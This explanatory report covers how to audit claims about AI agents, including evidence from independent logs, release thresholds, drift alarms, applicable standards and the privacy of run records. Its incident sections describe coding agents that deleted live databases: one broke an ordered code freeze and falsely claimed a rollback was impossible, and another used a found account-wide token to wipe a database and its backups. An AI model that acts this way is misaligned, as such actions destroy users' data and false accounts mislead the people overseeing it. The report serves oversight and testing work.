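Suppose the claim is that a supervisor approved every refund above $200, and the payment ledger shows 60 such refunds in November. If the approval log is complete and shows approvals for only 59 of them, the claim is contradicted, even though 98% of the refunds complied. If the records that might contain the missing approval are lost, the claim is undecidable. If all 60 refunds have approvals, the claim is supported, provided the agent could not pay a refund without it appearing in the ledger.

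Supporting a claim takes much more evidence than contradicting it, and a short proof shows why. Suppose the claim is that an agent sends emails only with approval, and its log contains two emails, both with valid approvals. In one history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell which history happened. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log wouldn't change this. A mail gateway that recorded the third email would let the auditor tell the two histories apart.

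If the records contain one authenticated email sent without the required approval, the claim is false, whatever other emails are missing.

The one exception may still take a lot of evidence to find. To show that an approval is missing, an evaluator needs an approval log that is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have given it. For an email sent on 6 March, that period could include much of February.

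The proof also assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never record an action that didn't happen. But Dai and colleagues made a coding harness record a statement that the model had never made. An auditor should therefore confirm the exception in an independent record before reporting a contradiction.

### Five sets of evidence for one claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through the email claim with records that the researchers constructed for teaching, without running an agent. In the example, a firm's agent reads one folder, summarises its documents and emails them. An authorisation server, run by another team, issues permissions called grants. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and hashes each attachment. Policy P-7 requires each grant to name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

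| Evidence | What it contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | The agent may email any domain and has an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| Three matching records | The agent, server and gateway logs agree on the recipient and attachment of one email | That email complied |
| A click without a grant | The agent's interface logged a confirmation for an email to a press address; the server has no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
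| A lost log | An email names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is gone | That email is undecidable |
| An extra email | The agent's signed log has three emails, and the gateway's has four | The fourth email is undecidable |

The configuration shows what the agent can do, but not what it did in March. It also shows that the agent can write to any domain, which is a separate weakness because its task involves only one outside lawyer.

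A different component wrote each of the three matching records. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash. This is good evidence that the claim holds for one email, but the auditor would need to match every other delivery in March before reporting that the evidence supports the claim.

The agent's log records a confirmation for the email to the press address, but the server has no grant for it. The gateway's log shows that the email was delivered, and the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, so this one email contradicts the claim.

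In the case of the lost log, the auditor reports the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, because somebody may have approved it during the missing hour. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

A lost hour can affect other emails too. The researchers assume the server's log was complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a grant for the press email, so the lost hour in their example must have come later. If it had come earlier, the missing entries might have included that grant, and the auditor could not have reported a contradiction.

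The server has no grant matching the extra email, but the auditor can't tell whether the email violates the claim because a person may have sent it from the agent's account. The auditor could tell if the gateway had also recorded which program sent each message. The email would be another violation if the agent sent it and the grant log is complete, but the claim doesn't cover emails sent by a person.

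A careless operator can benefit from this system, because if it loses the log that would have contradicted its claim, the claim becomes undecidable. Reporting the loss separately helps, but a buyer may also want a contract that requires the operator to produce enough evidence to support the claim, so that an undecidable verdict counts as a breach too.

### Why a click is weaker than a grant

The agent's own software recorded the confirmation for the press email. An auditor can conclude from this only that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. A faulty interface could show the user one document, record the click and send another.

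| | Click in the agent's interface | Grant under P-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who records it | The agent's software | The authorisation server |
| What it covers | Whatever the agent's software logs with it | A named recipient and the attachment's hash |
| What it establishes | The interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account | The account holder approved this file for this recipient |
| What remains unknown | Whether anybody approved this email | Whether the approver read or understood the file |

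Draft guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, draws the same distinction. It states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server can obtain the user's approval by sending a request to their phone, outside the agent's control. According to the draft, the existing protocol for this fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

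Some grants are not specific enough. According to the IETF draft, an ordinary access token can typically be used for many transactions. A user might give the agent permission to send email in general. That grant would be valid, but it wouldn't show that anyone had approved a particular attachment. P-7 therefore requires the recipient and hash.

The draft also describes transaction tokens, which carry details such as an amount and stop working if those details change. A token for a $240 refund couldn't be used to refund $310. But software can obtain a transaction token by exchanging a broader token, so the transaction token alone doesn't show that a supervisor saw the amount.

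The researchers acknowledge that a person who has to approve every email separately may soon approve them without reading, a risk they attribute to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. They point out that approval for a limited batch is just as checkable, but a person can also approve a batch without reading it. Evidence that supports the claim "a person approves every external email" therefore establishes only that somebody with the right account gave approval, which is less than most readers would assume.

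### What the method takes from professional auditing

The four elements come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting a job, a practitioner has to ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the necessary evidence. For a claim about an agent, the criteria come from the policy, the subject is the agent's actions over the period, and the evidence is the records.

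Another auditing standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). At the airline, tracing each refund in the run record to the payment ledger tests occurrence, and tracing each payment in the ledger back to the run record tests completeness.

The method leaves out several parts of a professional engagement, and its verdicts aren't assurance opinions. For example, it doesn't consider materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter to the people relying on the result. A single unapproved refund of $205 contradicts the claim as fully as 60 unapproved refunds would. The airline could instead claim that supervisors approve at least 99% of large refunds, but the decision rule would then need to include that tolerance.

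If 59 randomly chosen emails contain no violations, an evaluator can rule out a violation rate above 5% with 95% confidence, but can't conclude that every email complies. A single violation in the sample would disprove that claim, while supporting it requires matching all the records, which is practical only if a program can do most of the matching.

The method also has no rules about the auditor's independence. In the example, the authorisation server and mail gateway belong to other teams at the same firm. This separation helps an internal auditor who doubts the team running the agent, but it does little for a customer who distrusts the whole firm. The airline's claim about refunds is stronger in this respect because the ledger belongs to the payment company. A buyer should ask the vendor which party writes each record and whether the buyer's own auditor can obtain it.

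The researchers haven't tested whether auditors reach better verdicts with the method. They suggest planting known violations among complete records, then deleting fields or whole logs and counting correct verdicts and false contradictions. Until someone runs this test, the only support for the method is its logic and its resemblance to established practice.

### Other common claims

The same approach works for other statements that companies make about their agents:

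| Statement | Minimum evidence | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records with the same versions of the model, tool schemas and controls as those in force | That documentation of the model also covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison in both directions with an independent record | That no action bypassed both records |
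| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | A checkpoint held by another party, and an independent record to test completeness | That tampering is impossible, or that no event escaped both records |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | The version tested, results for each data source, a trivial baseline and a repeatable run | That the agent will do as well in a new setting |

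The researchers illustrate the last claim with CatchBench, their own benchmark. One of its tests is to flag which of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources give an agent more permissions than it needs. A set of five rules got an overall F1 score of 0.654, only slightly better than the 0.601 from flagging every configuration.

Scores also varied widely by source, from 0.411 to 0.961. The rules beat the trivial baseline on four of the six sources and fell slightly short on the other two. On the source where they scored 0.961, a rule that used only the order of items in the configuration scored a perfect 1. A high score there reflects how somebody assembled the data, so it is poor evidence that the rules can recognise excessive permissions. A buyer who saw only the overall score would not know this.

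### What the law requires

Of the documents discussed here, only the EU AI Act creates legal duties. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 14, which takes effect on the same dates, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The firm in the example could log every email and every click automatically and still be unable to support its claim about approvals. A log of approvals also doesn't show that the firm meets Article 14, because neither a click nor a grant reveals what the approver understood.

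Neither article is likely to cover the airline's refund agent, so a passenger or business partner who wants better records would have to get them by contract. A supported claim shows that the agent complied with the stated policy, but lawyers still have to decide whether the policy and the records satisfy the law.

### Standards and drafts

Standards could fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The German technical association VDE reports that a European companion, the draft standard prEN 18229-1, is intended for harmonisation under the AI Act. The draft covers using risk management to choose which events to log, the events that deployers should monitor,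 and the content of the instructions for use.

These standards were still in their final stages in September 2026. Smith (2026) noted in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither was final when they reached their spring milestones. An operator can use the drafts to plan, but shouldn't yet advertise conformity with a finished standard.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and covers only datasets and models. It leaves documentation of entire systems to future work because practices there are less mature. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes approval steps, permission limits and output filters. A company could therefore fill in the whole template without mentioning the approval step that its customers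 care about. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends adding fields for versioned controls such as approval steps.

The other NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals and explicitly includes agents. It is more relevant to claims about test results than to claims about what an agent has done in deployment.

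The IETF draft comes closest to the email case. It requires tamper-evident audit logs and lists their minimum contents, including the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the action requested, the authorisation decision and the time. But the list omits details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient or a refund's amount. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing whether the agent sent the approved email or a different one. The draft also leaves each organisation to set its own policy and compliance criteria.

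*Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that audit records connect a user's prompts and approvals with the resulting tool calls, including across company boundaries, and show how an agent's permissions change during a task. Such records would help the airline when a supervisor approves a refund in one system and a payment company carries it out in another. The paper is an individual proposal from May 2026 that expires on 19 November 2026, so it has less standing than the draft on authorisation, which an IETF working group has adopted.

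| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Law | Duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard in preparation | Final-draft stage in September 2026, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard in preparation | Submitted for enquiry in May 2026 and under approval in late September |
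| IETF agent authorisation draft | Internet draft | A new working-group version replaced the July text in September 2026 |
| NIST AI 300-1, on documentation | First public draft of voluntary guidance | Deadline for comments was 16 September 2026; NIST plans a revision and then submission to a standards body |
| NIST AI 200-2, on evaluation | First public draft | Comment period ended on 6 October 2026, according to NIST |

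In May 2026, Singapore took a broader approach by organising a meeting of researchers, companies and governments that produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. The principles create no legal duty, and one such as "human oversight" needs the same rewriting as a sales claim before anyone can check it.

An operator can supply the missing details without waiting for any of these documents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends naming a second system, such as a mail gateway or payment service, to record each kind of consequential action, and routinely comparing its records with the agent's. The second record should contain only the fields that the decision rule needs, and the operator should limit who can read it and how long it is kept. For the email claim, the gateway can store the recipient and the attachment's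 hash instead of the attachment.

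## Release decisions and evaluation during operation

The airline has to use its test results to decide whether to let the refund agent serve real customers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use, with stricter requirements where no person reviews its actions. They don't say what the levels should be, and Nian and colleagues don't give values for their run-record thresholds either.

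### A release table for the airline agent

Suppose the airline is considering two kinds of release. In the first, a clerk reviews each cancellation and its refund together and approves both before either happens. In the second, the agent handles refunds of up to $200 alone, and larger ones still go to a supervisor. The results below are invented. They cover a test of 600 independent requests, extra runs for consistency and recovery, and a one-day pilot in which clerks approved everything.

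| Measure | Limit with approval | Limit without approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5 for the weakest kind of request | At least 80% | At least 95% | 88% |
| Severe violations, 95% upper bound | 1% | 0.1% | None in 600 runs, so 0.5% |
| Minor violations | At most 5% of runs | At most 2% of runs | 9 in 600 runs (1.5%) |
| Double payments after an interrupted refund | None in 299 runs | None in 299 runs | None in 299 runs |
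| Refund rules that the record can settle | All | All | All |
| Payments that match the run records | At least 98% | All, or an explanation for each gap | 398 of 403 (98.8%) |

The agent can start work with approval but not without it, because it misses the stricter limits for consistency, severe violations and matching payments. Its low rate of minor violations doesn't make up for these failures. The agent committed no severe violations in the test, but the test was too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%. That would take about 2,400 more runs without a severe violation.

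If the clerk catches nine mistakes in ten, the two limits for severe violations allow the same rate to reach customers. At 400 requests a day, that is at most one severe violation every two or three days. Whether the airline can accept that rate is a matter of judgement. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, but the airline can check it by planting bad refunds in the clerk's queue.

The pass^5 limits correspond to success rates of about 96% and 99% per run if all requests of that kind are equally hard. With clerk approval, a failure mostly wastes the clerk's time, so the airline can tolerate more failures.

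The limit for double payments is the same in both columns because the clerk approves a refund once and doesn't see the agent retry it. The clerk also doesn't see the agent open a stranger's booking. For actions the clerk doesn't see, the airline needs the stricter limit in both releases, or a block in the booking system.

No study has yet calibrated thresholds like these. Doing so would require releasing agents with different test results and recording how often each one failed per request. Pan and colleagues note that researchers still lack field data linking each failure to the amount of use and the version of the system. They recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in the field. The release with approval could supply some of the missing evidence, although the clerks' checks would limit its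 quality. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that companies that treat good reliability scores as sufficient could use them to justify a premature release.

### Testing again after every change

Test results apply to the version the airline tested. Pan and colleagues advise documenting each change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. To do this, the airline can run a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions. It should also run these tasks on a schedule, because providers sometimes replace a model without changing its address.

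A fixed set can miss a real decline, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained.
- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
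- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because the bug affected only resumed sessions. The third change had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

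The airline's fixed set therefore needs unusual cases, such as a customer who replies two hours later, and it has to test the version customers get. The set also has to be run enough times. If Anthropic's 3% means three percentage points, the earlier formula for comparing agents gives 4 runs per version on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, but 76 on the 26 airline tasks.

Anthropic now runs broad tests on every change to the system prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also plans waiting periods and gradual rollouts. An airline that sent 5% of its 400 daily requests to a new version would need 15 days to collect 299 requests. If none of those led to a severe violation, the airline could rule out a severe violation rate of 1%.

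### Sampling live runs

A program can check every live run for simple facts, but people can read only a sample. Part of the sample should be random and part should come from the riskier requests, so the airline has to weight the results.

For example, an airline handles 280 large refunds and 2,520 other requests in a week, and staff read 70 of each. They find seven violations among the large refunds and one among the others. Each large refund they read represents 4 requests and each of the others represents 36, so the estimate is 7 × 4 + 1 × 36 = 64 violations, or 2.3% of all requests. Without weighting, the estimate would be 8 in 140, or 5.7%. The weighted estimate is still rough, because more than half of it comes from the one violation found among the other requests.

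When an agent issues refunds in live use, the correct amount is not known in advance, as it is in a test. Complaints are an unreliable way to find errors, because a customer who gets $310 instead of $240 has little reason to write in. Staff can instead calculate the correct refund for a random sample of cases without seeing what the agent paid.

The airline can't measure pass^k from live data either, because each request arrives once and the agent can't process it five times to check that it succeeds every time. The airline can copy live requests into its simulated system and repeat them there, but a language model then has to play the customer.

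### Telling drift from chance

If the agent normally hands 5% of its 400 daily requests to staff, it hands over 20 a day on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 34 requests. Chance alone would trigger it on about 0.2% of days, so an airline that watched ten such measures could expect about seven false alarms a year.

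This alarm is slow to detect small changes. If the rate rose permanently to 6%, or 24 a day, the alarm would go off on only about 3% of days. A cumulative sum works better:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + hand-overs today − 22)

The value 22 is halfway between the old average and the average the airline wants to detect. If there are 24 hand-overs every day, the total grows by 2 a day and passes an alarm level of 22 on the twelfth day.

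An alarm may go off because a storm has brought harder requests or because the provider has changed the model. Rerunning the fixed set helps to distinguish these causes. If the agent also does worse on that set, the agent has probably changed. If it doesn't, the airline should check its customers' requests and its live tools.

These calculations assume that events are independent, but failures often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues show how much this can matter in their analysis of 479 disengagements, events in which a self-driving car being tested in California left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had the most disengagements (224) but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles, while Zoox had 58 at a rate of 0.593. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The standard error rose to 1.6 points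 when Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation in the counts, and they could no longer distinguish the fall from zero.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

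Rabanser and colleagues argue that two of their measures could have given a warning before Replit's agent deleted a database. One measures how severe an agent's mistakes are, and the other measures whether it still obeys an instruction not to delete the database when that instruction is reworded. Both claims are plausible, but they were made in hindsight, and the researchers didn't test Replit's agent. An agent that deletes a database once in a thousand runs would probably pass a test of a few hundred runs.

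A simpler test is to use the agent's credentials during a freeze to try to delete a record from a copy of the live system. The tester doesn't have to wait for the agent to break the freeze. If the deletion works, the freeze is only an instruction, which an agent may eventually ignore. Replit's remedy addresses this weakness. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones. Developers now have to move changes into the live database themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

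Much of the public record consists of posts by Lemkin and Masad and screenshots of the agent explaining itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent wrote it had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to questions. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, as evidence from outside the agent showed. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback covers database changes, and the rollback then succeeded.

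NDTV reported that Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened". To do that, an investigator would need the database's own log of commands, with times and credentials, and the full input the model received just before the deletion.

### The PocketOS database deletion

The hosting company Railway published an account of a similar deletion in April 2026. It hosted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for deleting the database and all its volume-level backups.

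*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains how this was possible. The agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and used it to send a single delete request. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used deleted the data at once and made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data from separate disaster backups, but the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

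Two tests would have exposed these weaknesses. In the first, the tester lists every credential the agent can reach and, on a copy of the system, tries the most destructive request each one allows. A list of the agent's official tools isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands can use any token it finds. In the second, the tester deletes a test database and times the recovery.

Railway could identify the exact request and the token used to make it without relying on the agent's account, but not why the agent made the request. Abdelwahab writes that the agent thought deletion would help to fix something unrelated, which presumably comes from the agent's own explanation. Customers also used independent records. According to Particle News, rental firms reconstructed their reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

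Railway has an interest in how people see the incident, and its account also promotes its products for agents. Railway claims that the predefined tools in one of these products make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Predefined tools limit what an agent can reach, but the airline agent has only predefined tools and can still refund the wrong card.

### Rehearsing a reconstruction

Lemkin and PocketOS both had to find out in the middle of an emergency whether their data still existed. The airline can practise beforehand. Somebody plants an incident in the simulated airline and gives an examiner nothing but a complaint, such as "your agent cancelled my flight". The examiner then has to answer five questions from the records:

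| Question | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Has the agent stopped making such changes? | 15 minutes |
| Which other customers did it affect? | 2 hours |
| What did it change, and can the airline undo it? | 4 hours |
| Who approved the change? | 1 day |
| What caused it? | 3 days |

The airline also chooses these limits, and should base them on how quickly the harm would grow. The person who planted the incident knows the correct answers, so the airline can count a wrong answer as a failure even if it came quickly. The records should include a false statement by the agent, such as that nobody can restore the booking, so that the airline can see whether the examiner checks it against the reservation system. A second rehearsal can leave out one log, or take place while the engineer who built the harness is on holiday.

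### What companies do

In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone or were working to allow this within a year. In August the share was 56%, including 32% who already allowed it. The share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

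The direction of the change is less certain than those figures suggest. The August figure comes from about 118 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these respondents chose to take part. More of them were final decision-makers than in July, although the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Real growth that fast is hard to believe, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. An earlier survey in the series, which Machine Learning Times republished, put the share at two thirds, so July's figure may have been unusually high.

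In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year. Such failures are therefore common across companies, but the figure does not measure how often a tested agent fails, because a company with one failure in a million requests counts the same as one with hundreds.

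*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output. Companies that can't measure output quality would have no results to enter in a release table.

### Personal data in run records

A full record of a refund can contain a passenger's name, card details and reason for travelling, such as a funeral. Pan and colleagues accept that a company may protect sensitive content, provided that enough remains to reconstruct the event. The airline can do this by keeping different parts of the record for different times:

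| Part of the record | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Identity result, amount, payment reference, approval, times | Auditors and complaints staff | As long as a passenger can dispute the refund |
| Full conversation and model input | Investigators, for a stated case | 90 days |
| Sampled runs, with names and card details removed | Reviewers | Until the next release decision |

Keeping the model's full input for 90 days is a compromise, since nobody can re-run a decision to find its cause once that input is deleted. If 95% of complaints arrive within 60 days, the input will still be available for most investigations. The airline also needs a way to stop the deletion for any run under investigation.

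Deleting a passenger's entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The airline can avoid this by storing the personal text separately and putting only a hash of it in the chain. The hash should cover the text together with a long random value. Without that value, someone could hash every possible six-character booking reference, about 2.2 billion of them, and find the match within minutes. When the airline deletes the text and the random value, the chain still passes verification, and the remaining hash reveals nothing about the passenger.

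The airline should log who reads the records, and those readers shouldn't be able to edit the log. If an outside company's model judges the runs, that company also receives the passengers' data, so the airline should remove names and card details before sending the runs.
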